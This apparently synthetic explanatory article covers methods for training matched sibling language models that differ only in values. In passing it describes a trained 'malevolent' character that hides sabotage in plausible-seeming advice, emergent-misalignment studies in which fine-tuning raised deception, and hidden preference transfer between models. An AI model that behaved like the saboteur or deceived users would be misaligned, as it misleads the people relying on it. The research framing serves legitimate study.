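# Building language models that share a base and a level of capability but differ in values

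## What matched sibling models are

Sibling models are language models trained from the same starting point, by the same procedure, towards different values. Researchers use them in experiments on influence, where two models discuss a question and the experimenter wants to know why one of them changed its answer.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a set of this kind in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They trained one copy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to judge actions by their consequences and another to judge them by duties that hold whatever the consequences. In an invented conversation, these two models discuss a pharmacist who has promised her last dose of a drug to a patient arriving tomorrow. Two other patients come in today, and half a dose would be enough for each. The consequence-trained model says she should split the dose,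 and the duty-trained model says she should keep her promise. After they exchange four messages, the duty-trained model changes its answer and says she should split the dose.

The duty-trained model may have changed its answer because of its partner's values, expressed in an argument about helping two patients instead of one. But the partner may also have been the more skilled reasoner, in which case it might have won the exchange even if the two had swapped positions. Or it may have written longer replies in a more confident tone. The partner's values, skill and prose may even have had little to do with the change. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports an experiment in which six models answered moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three. In groups, all six found it more acceptable to harm one person directly to benefit a larger number. The answer in the pharmacist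 case changed in the same direction, so an experimenter could easily mistake this group effect for the influence of a consequentialist partner. Matching the two models does not remove the effect, so the experimenter also needs a control conversation, for instance between two copies of the duty-trained model.

### How training puts values into a model

A language model is a program that takes any stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is. It writes by picking one token after another. What it has learned is stored in numbers called weights, and a "7 billion" model has 7 billion of them. Developers first set the weights by pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text.

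A base model is the saved state of the weights from which the siblings start. It may be only pretrained, or it may already be instruction-tuned, meaning trained to answer requests. Many papers use the term only for the first kind, so it helps to state which kind a study used. The two kinds respond very differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which is only pretrained, gives the right name and then continues through executive orders, gambling law and plant-breeding treaties. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences.

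This further training, called fine-tuning, changes the model's weights using a smaller, chosen dataset. A LoRA adapter reduces the computing resources needed because the researcher freezes the base model's weights and trains only a small set of added ones. Two siblings can then be a single frozen model with two interchangeable adapters. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used adapters to train eleven characters on each of three instruction-tuned models.

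Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts with finished answers, making those answers more probable, token by token. Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. It makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Lambert points out that preference training operates on whole responses and supplies examples to avoid as well as examples to follow.

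A reward model is a separate model, usually trained on preference pairs, that scores responses. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained writes its own responses, and the training procedure adjusts that model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on the preference pairs directly, without a reward model.

A constitution is a written list of principles or first-person traits that researchers use to generate or judge training data. Del Pinal and colleagues wrote four, for a consequentialist, a deontological (duty-based), a virtuous and a subordinate agent. Their base model was a Mistral-7B that they had first instruction-tuned only to be helpful. So when a prompt asked whether morning or night was the better time to steal from a convenience store, it began to weigh up traffic and security cameras. A much larger model, working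 from one of the constitutions, criticised that reply and rewrote it as a refusal. The prompt and the rewritten answer became one training example. They trained each main model on 500 of these safety examples and 500 ordinary helpfulness examples, using the same prompts for every constitution.

### What a shared base holds fixed

Research on how models descend from one another already uses the word "sibling". *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) defines siblings as models fine-tuned from the same parent, whether the fine-tuning updated all the weights or only an adapter. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses the word the same way for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models. Under this definition, a translation system and a chatbot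 can be siblings.

For experiments on values, sibling models are two or more models that researchers fine-tune from the same base model with the same procedure but different value specifications. A value specification determines which values the training is meant to instil. It can be a constitution, a set of preference labels, a reward model or a utility function. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes siblings fine-tuned from GPT-4o, each on the choices that would maximise a different utility function.

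Siblings have, by construction, the same pretraining data, the same architecture (the layout of the network) and the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens). They share knowledge only to a degree, but there is good evidence that most of it survives fine-tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared pretrained-only models with their fine-tuned descendants. They fed a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its internal state at one position with the state from a matching true statement about Paris. If the replacement moved the model's verdict from false towards true, they treated that position as holding part of the relevant knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting maps before and after instruction-tuning correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The internal direction that separates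 true from false statements also stayed similar. The study covered simple facts and ordinary fine-tuning, and it compared parent with child rather than sibling with sibling, but two children that are each this similar to the parent must also be similar to each other.

Fine-tuning can change everything else. In the same study, the direction that governs refusal of harmful requests differed between parent and child. Two children of one base can also differ in values even when nobody intended it. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained-only models on two popular general-purpose datasets and then asked them about immigration. Training Llama-3-3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral stance by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised it by only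 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. A researcher who changes the prompts or the source of the answers along with the constitution therefore can't tell which change caused a difference in values.

When two models share a base, training one on the other's output can also pass on preferences that the output never mentions. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave a model a preference for an animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained another model on the numbers. The second model often acquired the preference. In tests on Pythia models, mostly of 160 million parameters, the student ended up with a stronger preference than any control model in 97% of runs when teacher and student were copies of the same model, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and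 had seen their pretraining data in a different order, this happened in 19% of runs, with a median rise of 0.8 points. The result does not carry over to two siblings that merely talk, because ordinary conversation doesn't change their weights. It would matter in an experiment that fine-tunes one sibling on the other's transcripts.

### Two companies' models, or one model with two prompts

Training siblings takes work. The easiest way to get two models that disagree is to use two companies' products. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) distinguishes three grades of kinship: models of independent origin, models of the same series that differ mainly in size, and models with a shared base. Two companies' models belong to the first grade, the most distant. In the paper's comparison of more than 110 pairs of open models, the weights alone were enough to clearly distinguish the shared-base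 pairs from the others, so researchers can check a claim of common descent when the models are open.

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) shows how hard it is to explain one model's influence on another when the two aren't matched. The study had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all since superseded, assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. In one format, two models answered at the same time and then, if they disagreed, read each other's reasons and answered again. Claude changed its first verdict in 28.2% of the dilemmas it discussed with GPT, and GPT changed its own in 3.1%. GPT appealed more often to personal autonomy and Claude more often to constructive dialogue, but the gap doesn't show that autonomy makes the better argument, because it reversed when the models took turns. With Claude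 speaking first, nearly 90% of the debates ended in agreement within one round, against about 40% with GPT first, so GPT was now more likely to adopt its partner's opening verdict. The two models also differ in pretraining data, architecture, fine-tuning and writing style, any of which might affect which one yields.

The other shortcut is to give one model two different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The weights are then identical, but the values last only as long as the model keeps following the prompt. Maiya and colleagues gave models a character by either system prompt or fine-tuning, then told them to drop any role-play and respond naturally. The prompted characters frequently reverted to the usual helpful assistant, while the trained ones held up better on average. In an influence experiment, such a reversion would be hard to tell from persuasion,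 because a partner's objections also press a model to give up its position. Prompts may also have only a shallow effect. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen instructed their models to emphasise empathy, the models invoked that value 20 to 40% more, but the course of the debates stayed largely the same.

Fine-tuned values can also weaken during a conversation. Maiya and colleagues had the original Llama 3.1 8B write the first reply in a conversation and a fine-tuned version write the next. They then tested how well a classifier could recognise the intended character in the second reply. Its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.79 for versions with preference training only, and 0.95 after a further round of supervised fine-tuning on the models' own self-descriptions and conversations with themselves. How firmly the values hold depends on the training method, so it is worth measuring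 before the siblings interact.

### The three requirements

The two models in a matched pair must differ in values, match in capability, and match in style and length. Each requirement bears on one of the explanations for the duty-trained model's change of answer.

Siblings must differ measurably in the values that training was meant to change, and this measured difference is called the value contrast. Del Pinal and colleagues tested for it by asking each model whether it would say each of 360 statements about ethical beliefs and dispositions. Consequentialist training made the model more utilitarian and less deontological, and deontological training had the opposite effect. Training may change one sibling more than the other. *MoralReason* (2025) describes a pair trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained-only model, using reinforcement learning towards utilitarian or deontological reasoning.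 On unfamiliar dilemmas, the utilitarian sibling's score for its own framework rose from 0.207 to 0.964, while the deontological sibling's rose from 0.207 to only 0.657. If the deontological sibling gave way more often in a debate, the weaker effect of its training would be an obvious possible explanation.

Capability is what a model can do when it is trying to do the task well. Sibling models need to match in capability because a more capable partner may prevail regardless of its values. Value training can also change whether a model tries, so a lower test score does not necessarily mean lower capability. Two fine-tuned models will never match exactly, so in practice they count as matched if the difference between them is smaller than a margin the experimenter sets before testing.

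Style (tone, expressed confidence and formatting) and length are easy to disturb, because the methods that instil values also affect them. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and lists length bias among its known problems. Supervised fine-tuning can disturb them too. The subordinate model of Del Pinal and colleagues hedged so heavily that it seldom agreed with statements about deferring to authority, even though it openly disagreed with only 5% of them. A partner that hedges like this might well be less persuasive because of its hedging, not its deference. The consequentialist and deontological models from the same study showed the difference in values that the pharmacist case needs. However, the study's two benchmarks measure safety and ethical outlook, so a high score on either doesn't show that the models reason equally well or write at equal length.

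## What should differ between the siblings and what should stay the same

Two value specifications can conflict on one prompt and agree on another, so they are opposed only on particular prompts. For example, a consequentialist and a deontologist might disagree about whether a pharmacist should break a promise, but neither would help a thief choose when to rob a shop.

### When two specifications are opposed

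Suppose a model that followed the first specification perfectly would answer a prompt with response A, and one that followed the second perfectly would answer with response B. The specifications are opposed on that prompt if A is better than B under the first and worse under the second. The extent of their opposition over a set of prompts is the share on which this happens, which might be 5% or 90%. If one specification doesn't rank A and B, the siblings may still answer differently, but not because their values are opposed.

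The simplest way to get opposed specifications is to rank the same values in opposite orders. Both constitutions could include candour and kindness, but one would put candour first when the two conflict and the other would put kindness first. Both siblings would prefer an answer that is candid and kind to one that is neither, but they would respond differently to, for example, a nervous author's weak first manuscript. Everything else in the two constitutions can be identical, which makes this the easiest kind of pair to match.

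Specifications can also rest on different theories of what makes an action right. Such specifications may recommend the same action most of the time, for different reasons, and an experimenter can't tell from the theories alone how often the recommendations will conflict.

Two specifications can differ without being opposed. If a researcher trains one sibling to care about animals and the other on ordinary helpful answers, the second specification contains nothing about animals, so the second sibling keeps whatever attitude to them the base model had. Del Pinal and colleagues had this problem with virtue ethics. Their helpful-only model already tended to agree with virtue-ethical statements, so training on the virtuous constitution had little room to show an effect. A neutral sibling is useful as a control, but it can't replace a sibling trained on opposing values.

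### Three pairs

The consequentialist and deontological constitutions openly contradict each other. The first gives past commitments no weight of their own, while the second holds that a duty to someone who has received a promise remains even when breaking it would do more good. The pharmacist's case involves this disagreement. But both constitutions also have clauses that narrow the gap. The deontological one allows exceptions in catastrophes, and the consequentialist one lets an agent follow rules of thumb that reliably lead to good outcomes, so a consequentialist sibling could keep the promise without violating its constitution.

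The two theories agree even more often on the safety prompts used for the value training. One prompt asked for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The critique written from the consequentialist constitution was based on the distress and lost productivity this would cause, but the revised answer included the line "intentionally harming others is never the right path", which a deontologist could also have written. The trained models still ended up with different ethical views, so training can instil opposed values even through prompts on which both theories recommend the same action. Since the value training used only safety prompts, we can't tell from the study whether prompts on which the theories conflict would have worked better.

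Maiya and colleagues trained a much more extreme pair. Their loving character deeply loves all living beings and offers kind, hopeful support. Their malevolent character, which they call "misaligned", is a saboteur that hides malice in helpful-looking advice. By the definition above, the two are opposed on nearly every request for advice.

But they are also opposed on accuracy, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. The malevolent constitution calls for information that sounds plausible but may mislead the user. The teacher model, which writes the training answers, followed it, so many of the answers to LIMA, a general-purpose set of prompts, were subtly wrong. If the malevolent sibling scores lower on a test of factual knowledge, as it did in the study, it may know just as much as the other and be answering wrongly because of its training. If it scores the same, it isn't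 following its constitution on those questions. No score can show both that the siblings match in accuracy and that the value training worked. An influence experiment would have the same problem, because a listener that changed its answer might simply have accepted a false statement of fact.

A researcher who wants a bad character can avoid this by making the siblings conflict only in their aims. A constitution for a selfish adviser could require it to state facts correctly but recommend whatever benefits the user at other people's expense. Researchers could also pair two benevolent characters. Maiya and colleagues also trained a "flourishing" character, which tells hard truths for the good of humanity. When they measured which traits their models preferred to express, the flourishing character was more focused on ethics and less sycophantic than the loving one, while the loving one was gentler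 and more contemplative. This contrast is smaller, but neither character's description calls for misleading anyone.

The subordinate and virtuous constitutions of Del Pinal and colleagues are the nearest published pair to a deferential and an autonomous sibling. The subordinate assistant obeys lawful and reasoned commands and doesn't choose its own final ends. The virtuous assistant evaluates every instruction and refuses the harmful or degrading ones. Its constitution gives positive grounds for refusing, so neither constitution is merely the absence of the other. The two assistants are opposed when a human gives a lawful instruction that the assistant judges to be bad, and they agree on most everyday requests.

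This pair differs in more than deference, though. The virtuous constitution also requires help in proportion to the need, explicit marking of uncertainty, and reasons for every refusal. The subordinate one has no such rules, so the siblings' responses could easily differ in length and expressed confidence. The two constitutions are also less clearly opposed than the consequentialist and deontological ones. Del Pinal and colleagues removed the labels from their constitutions and had two language models rate each text from 0 to 10 on how well it reflected each of two philosophical sources. The consequentialist and deontological texts scored 10 for their own theory and 0 or 1 for the rival. The subordinate text scored 9 for its own source, Aristotle's account of the natural slave, but 2 or 3 for virtue ethics, perhaps because it prescribes habits such as discipline and temperance.

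Deference is also an awkward value for research on influence because it directly affects how readily a model gives way. When two models talk, each typically receives its partner's messages as user messages, so a sibling trained to obey users might yield to any partner, whatever the partner's values. Maiya and colleagues used this setup when they had models converse with themselves, swapping the roles at each turn, and they added a system prompt telling the model that the "user" was another copy of the same AI. Such a prompt might help if the constitution reserves authority for humans, but an experimenter would need to check.

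### Finding prompts on which the values conflict

If one response is best under both specifications, two siblings that follow them perfectly will both give it. Even if the specifications are opposed, these siblings will therefore behave differently only on conflict prompts, where no single response is best under both. A general test set hides this difference. If 5% of its prompts involve a conflict, siblings that disagree on all of them will still behave alike on the other 95%.

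Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) produced conflict prompts on a large scale for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a project from Anthropic's fellows programme. They wanted to find faults in model specifications, the documents that set out how a company's models should behave. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. For each pair, a language model wrote a user's request that an assistant could not answer without trading one value off against the other, then two more versions in which the user already leaned towards one side. Three models shared the writing because each tended towards particular topics and a particular style. After discarding refusals and incomplete outputs, the researchers had over 410,000 prompts, of which they counted 300,000 as distinct.

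In one scenario, an internet company serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas and wants to know whether to charge the poorer customers less. The conflict is between social equity and business effectiveness. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

They put the prompts to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all since superseded. For each prompt, Claude Opus 4 wrote a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and placed each model's actual answer on that scale. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and used the larger figure as the measure of disagreement, with the threshold for high disagreement set at 1.5. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest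 scores, so at this threshold at least two models must be three or more points apart. For a pair of siblings, the same threshold would require a gap of at least three points on one of the values, enough to go from favouring it to opposing it.

At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the 300,000 prompts. Most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000, which is less than a quarter of the total, even though the prompts were written to force a choice. A researcher with a particular pair of specifications can therefore expect to discard many candidate prompts. It would also be better to start from the values at issue, such as keeping a promise and helping more people, than from random pairs of values.

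Disagreement between models doesn't by itself show that their specifications conflict. The five OpenAI models in the study were all meant to follow the same published specification, yet they disagreed strongly on 26,295 prompts after near-duplicates were removed. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether answers complied with that specification, and the judges agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Much of their disagreement came from reading the same principle differently. Siblings could likewise differ on a prompt because a constitution is vague. To guard against this, a researcher can ask several judges what each specification recommends for a prompt, and keep the prompt only if the judges agree on both recommendations and the two recommendations differ.

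Test prompts shouldn't be chosen based on where the trained siblings disagree. Some of those disagreements will be accidents of sampling, so a test selected this way will overstate the difference in the siblings' values. A sibling that tends to agree with users would appear to hold whatever value the user favours, so a fair test includes equal numbers of prompts slanted each way.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the values they used came from Claude's conversations and that Claude models did most of the judging, which biases the collection towards values Claude models tend to express. They also note that differences in pretraining may have caused some of the disagreement, a problem that a shared base model removes.

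### What both siblings must share

Everything in the following table affects how a fine-tuned model behaves, whatever values it is learning.

| Keep the same | Reason |
|---|---|
| Training prompts | Different prompts teach different subjects and habits, which can look like a difference in values. |
| Number of examples | More examples usually move a model further from the base model, so one sibling could hold its values more firmly. |
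| Teacher model | A student picks up its teacher's knowledge and prose along with the values. |
| Form and length of the constitution | A longer or more concrete text gives the teacher more to act on, and rules about tone change the style. |
| Optimizer settings | The learning rate, batch size and adapter size affect how far training moves the weights. |
| Training steps | Each step updates the weights once, so extra steps are extra training. |
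| Chat template | This is the markup that separates the user's words from the model's. Trained behaviour may be weaker in an unfamiliar format. |
| Decoding settings | These govern how the model picks tokens. A higher temperature makes answers more varied, and a length limit cuts off the wordier sibling. |

The best evidence on shared prompts comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause this. They also trained a control for each dataset. For twelve of the datasets, the control used the same prompts with good answers instead of harmful ones.

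The study measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on prompts from outside the training domain. It calculated the shift in each as (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*), where *r* and *r′* are the rates of bad behaviour before and after training. This expresses the increase as a share of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 10% to 55% gives a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for the controls. The gap was largest for deception, at 0.429 for the harmful datasets and −0.114 for the controls. Capability scores changed little, falling by an average of 1.36 percentage points with the harmful datasets and rising by 0.14 with the controls. So with the prompts held fixed, the content of the answers accounted for nearly all of the change in behaviour.

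The exception was secure code, the control for insecure code, which shares less than 5% of its prompts with its harmful counterpart. It shifted one model, Ministral-3-14B, by 0.275, while no other control shifted any model by more than 0.090. Domingues and colleagues treat the result as a possible confound, since training on any kind of code may have caused part of the shift. The dataset hardly affected the other seven models, and Ministral was also the model that the harmful datasets shifted most, by 0.565 on average. Still, the large unexplained shift came from the only control with different prompts, and a researcher who had trained only Ministral could not have told how much of the effect came from the insecure answers.

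The study supports the use of shared prompts, but it doesn't show what happens when both siblings learn something new. The controls learned the kind of good answers that instruction-tuned models mostly give already, so it isn't surprising that they barely changed. Two opposed constitutions might each change the base model a lot and have their own side effects.

Published recipes sometimes vary the prompts between characters. Maiya and colleagues used LIMA for every character but added prompts written for each constitution, which made training more efficient. For a matched pair, a researcher could pool the extra prompts from both constitutions and have the teacher answer each one once in each character.

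Even if both siblings learn from the same teacher, it may not play both parts equally well. A teacher with strong safety training might play a kind character more convincingly than a ruthless one. Del Pinal and colleagues chose Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 405B, partly because a model with heavier safety training might have interacted unpredictably with their constitutions. Their four constitutions each have ten articles, but they differ in form. The consequentialist and deontological ones state abstract theory, while the virtuous and subordinate ones tell "the assistant" what to do. A consequentialist sibling and a virtuous one would therefore differ in how directly their constitutions addressed the model, as well as in ethics.

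Siblings trained on the same number of examples can still get different amounts of training. Domingues and colleagues allowed about 16,000 tokens per training step, so a dataset with longer answers needs more steps. One pass through 5,000 examples takes about 61 steps if they average 200 tokens and about 92 if they average 300. If the number of steps were fixed instead, the sibling with longer answers would see fewer examples. Examples, tokens and steps can all be equal only if the siblings' answers are similar in length.

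Equal settings may also have almost no effect on some base models. The same recipe shifted Qwen3.8-27B by just 0.001 on average, possibly because the adapters reached the attention layers in only 16 of its 64 blocks. It makes sense to test a recipe on the base model before building a pair.

Even when every other setting is equal, siblings can differ by chance, because the random seed determines things like the adapter's starting weights and the order of the examples. Domingues and colleagues say in their main text that each control shared a seed with its harmful counterpart, but an appendix lists the adapter seed among the differences. Either way, they trained each combination only once, so their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs. For siblings, the remedy is to train each specification with several seeds, using the same seeds for both specifications, and to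 check that the difference between specifications is larger than the difference between runs of the same one.

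## Training siblings from opposed preferences and rewards

Researchers can use preference training to teach two siblings opposed values from the same text. Each prompt has two answers, one to suit each specification, and the siblings' training data differ only in which answer is marked as chosen.

### The DPO loss

Training lowers a number called the loss. DPO calculates it for each preference pair:

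*m* = log [*π*(chosen) / *π*₀(chosen)] − log [*π*(rejected) / *π*₀(rejected)]

loss = −log *σ*(*βm*)

Here *π*(chosen) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole chosen response, given the prompt. *π*₀(chosen) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the start of DPO. The first logarithm therefore measures how much more likely the chosen response has become since then, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. Their difference, *m*, is the margin.

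The logistic function *σ*(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1, so *m* is 0, *σ* is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. As *m* grows, the loss falls towards 0.

The constant *β* determines how large the margin *m* must be before the loss levels off. At *β* = 0.1, a common setting, *σ*(*βm*) reaches 0.9 only when *m* is about 22. Over responses of 200 tokens, that takes a relative change of only about 0.11 per token. With a larger *β* the loss levels off at a smaller margin, which keeps the model closer to the reference.

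The formula comes from the reinforcement learning problem of maximizing expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the log ratio between two models' probabilities that is zero when the models are identical. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential of that response's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving this for the reward gives *β* log(*π*/*π*₀) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two responses to one prompt, so *βm* is the difference between their rewards, and DPO needs no separate reward model.

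The loss depends only on that difference. If both responses become half as likely, *m* stays the same, so the loss can fall even as both responses become rarer and other answers replace them. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a sibling will write answers like the chosen ones.

### Mirrored preference pairs

Suppose a nervous user shares the first chapter of their first novel and asks whether it is ready to send to literary agents. The candid answer is "Not yet. Nothing happens until page nine, and the dialogue repeats the narration." The kind answer is "Starting a novel takes courage, and your narrator has real warmth. Be proud of this." The candid sibling trains on this pair with the candid answer labeled as chosen and the kind answer as rejected, while the kind sibling trains on the same pair with the labels swapped.

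Training changes the weights using the gradient of the loss, the rate at which the loss would rise as each weight increases. Let *D* be the gradient of log *π*(candid) minus the gradient of log *π*(kind). At the first step, the candid sibling's gradient is −(*β*/2)*D*, with the factor of a half because *m* is still 0. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of *m*, so the kind sibling's gradient is +(*β*/2)*D*. The two gradients are exactly opposite for each pair, and so are their sums over any batch of pairs.

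This holds only if the siblings start with identical weights (including any adapter weights), see the same first batch and use no dropout. Any adapter must also leave the model's outputs unchanged at the start, or *m* won't be 0. Common optimizers preserve the symmetry unless they use weight decay, which moves both siblings the same way by slightly shrinking all their weights.

The symmetry starts to break after the first step. In a neural network, the effect of changing one weight depends on the others, and the siblings now have different weights, so the same pair gives each of them a different *D*. They would remain mirror images throughout training if log probabilities changed in strict proportion to the weights.

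Even siblings with equal margins can differ in how often they give their intended answers, because a margin measures the change from the base model. Suppose the base model gives the kind answer nine times the probability of the candid one, and each sibling then reaches a margin of 2. The kind sibling favours the kind answer by about 66 to 1, while the candid sibling still favours the kind answer by about 1.2 to 1.

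Mirrored pairs automatically meet several of the requirements for a matched pair, because both siblings train on the same prompts, the same responses from the same teacher, and the same number of tokens. But DPO also pushes the siblings apart on every other feature that distinguishes the two answers, including length. If the candid answers contain more factual errors, the candid sibling learns to make errors and the kind one learns to avoid them. Preference datasets that rank answers by general quality are a poor source of mirrored pairs because one sibling would learn to prefer bad answers. Supervised fine-tuning reduces this problem because each sibling imitates only its own answers, so both learn what those answers have in common, such as fluent prose.

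### Reversing a value by subtracting weights

Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, trained models on dilemmas that each set two values against each other, chosen from honesty, justice and autonomy. In one, a teenager must decide whether to tell their parents that a younger child has been lying about homework. GPT-4o wrote 4,000 dilemmas for each pair of values, and a second model proposed corrections to about a third of them. For DPO, the chosen and rejected responses were just the letters of the two options, so they can't differ in length. Reversing which value ranks higher swaps the chosen and rejected letters.

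The starting models were Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, apparently with pretraining only. Before fine-tuning, they answered almost at random, often picking whichever option came first. After supervised fine-tuning on 3,200 dilemmas, they chose the intended option at least 98% of the time on unseen dilemmas, for every pair of values and in all five languages tested. On 60 dilemmas written by people, they scored above 90%. DPO did nearly as well. These results show that small models can learn a ranking of two values, but picking a letter doesn't show that they can defend that ranking in conversation.

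Agarwal and Choudhury also tried to produce the opposite sibling without training it. They subtracted the starting weights from the trained weights to get a task vector, the total change from training. They then subtracted this vector from the starting model to reverse the values, but the resulting model produced garbage. Training had also taught the model to answer in the required format, and the subtraction reversed that as well.

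To separate the two, they took a pair of models trained on opposite rankings of two other values and averaged their task vectors. The opposed preferences should roughly cancel, leaving what both models had learned about following instructions. They removed this instruction component from the original task vector, subtracted only the remainder, and added some of the instruction component back. They searched for the best amounts on a separate set of dilemmas.

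The 3-billion-parameter reversed model kept at least 97% of the accuracy of a fully trained one, except on honesty against justice in Hindi, where it kept 85%. The 1-billion-parameter model kept at least 93% for justice against autonomy and at least 80% for the other two pairs. Random guessing would keep about 51%, so these percentages make the method look better than it is.

The result is some evidence that a ranking of two values can be separated from the ability to answer at all. It also shows that opposed siblings share part of what they learn, since the task vectors of exact mirror images would average to zero. But the researchers couldn't combine values with this method. A model made from the vectors for honesty over justice and justice over autonomy answered almost at random when honesty conflicted with autonomy. A sibling made by subtraction also hasn't gone through the same training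 as its partner, so the method may be more useful for studying a matched pair than for building one.

### A separate dataset for each value

Mirrored pairs need two answers that suit opposite specifications. Existing preference data rarely comes in that form, so researchers often collect a different dataset for each value. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), to predict how training a model on one value would change its adherence to others. The values came from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models.

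They started from four pretrained-only Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. These needed some instruction-tuning before DPO, but general-purpose instruction data can change a model's values by itself. So the researchers took about 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, an open instruction dataset, and had a language model discard any that touched on one of 66 listed values. They then drew 19,748 of the remaining examples, keeping roughly the original mix of subjects, and trained all four models on them.

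This shared stage is worth copying because it gives every later sibling the same instruction-tuned starting point and removes one source of unintended values. But "value-neutral" only means neutral on the 66 listed values, as judged by one model. About 11% of the examples came from two datasets about safety and jailbreaks, so the stage may still have taught the models something about when to refuse.

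For the DPO stage, Liu and colleagues had the same judge label 334,610 existing preference pairs from six public datasets. A pair counted as relevant to a value if the judge's probabilities of preferring each response under that value differed by at least 0.5. They then assigned each relevant pair to at most one value, which gave 49 values 4,000 pairs each. They trained a separate checkpoint of each model for each value, using the same settings and one pass through the data.

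The researchers tested each checkpoint on scenarios where two values conflict, and expressed the change in its adherence to a value as a share of the largest possible change in that direction. For Qwen-3-8B, training on a value raised adherence to that value by 0.33 on average. It also changed adherence to the other values by 0.18 on average, counting rises and falls alike, so the side effects were more than half as large as the intended effect.

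When the datasets don't overlap, it is hard to tell where such side effects come from, because no two checkpoints trained on the same prompts. A dataset for giving substantive medical guidance will contain more medical questions than one for treating political views fairly, and the two may also differ in sources, writers and typical length. If the medical checkpoint later hedges more, it might have learned this from the value or from how people answer medical questions.

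Separate datasets don't isolate the values, because a preference pair assigned to honest feedback may be just as relevant to disagreeing with experts. The 49 values also aren't opposites of one another. They were chosen to map how values affect each other, which suits many separate datasets, but two of the resulting checkpoints would be poorly matched siblings. Reversing the labels within a single value's 4,000 pairs would give a much better-controlled comparison, provided that the rejected answers were otherwise as good as the chosen ones.

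### Specifying values with a utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, so a researcher can compute the right choice for each sibling instead of asking a judge. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* applies this to a game in which one player cooperates or defects and the other then responds. In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the defector gets 90.

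The self-interested agent maximises its own expected payoff. It assumes that an opponent will return cooperation 28% of the time and will cooperate after a defection 11% of the time, rates that come from experiments with people. When it moves first, its expected payoff is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 points from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it cooperates. When it moves second, it always defects, because defecting earns 90 points instead of 81 if the opponent cooperated and 38 instead of 34 if the opponent defected.

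The moral agent also asks what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Its utility is

(1 − *κ*) × (payoff against the expected opponent) + *κ* × (payoff if the opponent used the same strategy)

with *κ* set to 0.5. In the same game, defecting against a cooperative first player gains 9 points. But if both players followed that strategy they would average 62 points, against 81 if both returned cooperation. The moral agent therefore returns it. The two utility functions recommend different actions only at this one point in the game, so an experimenter knows exactly where to look for a difference.

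The researchers made each agent by fine-tuning GPT-4o, which was already instruction-tuned, on 400 games with worked solutions. When the other player had cooperated, the self-interested agent cooperated in none of the test games, the moral agent in 89%, and the original GPT-4o in 98%. Most of the contrast between the two agents therefore came from changing the self-interested one.

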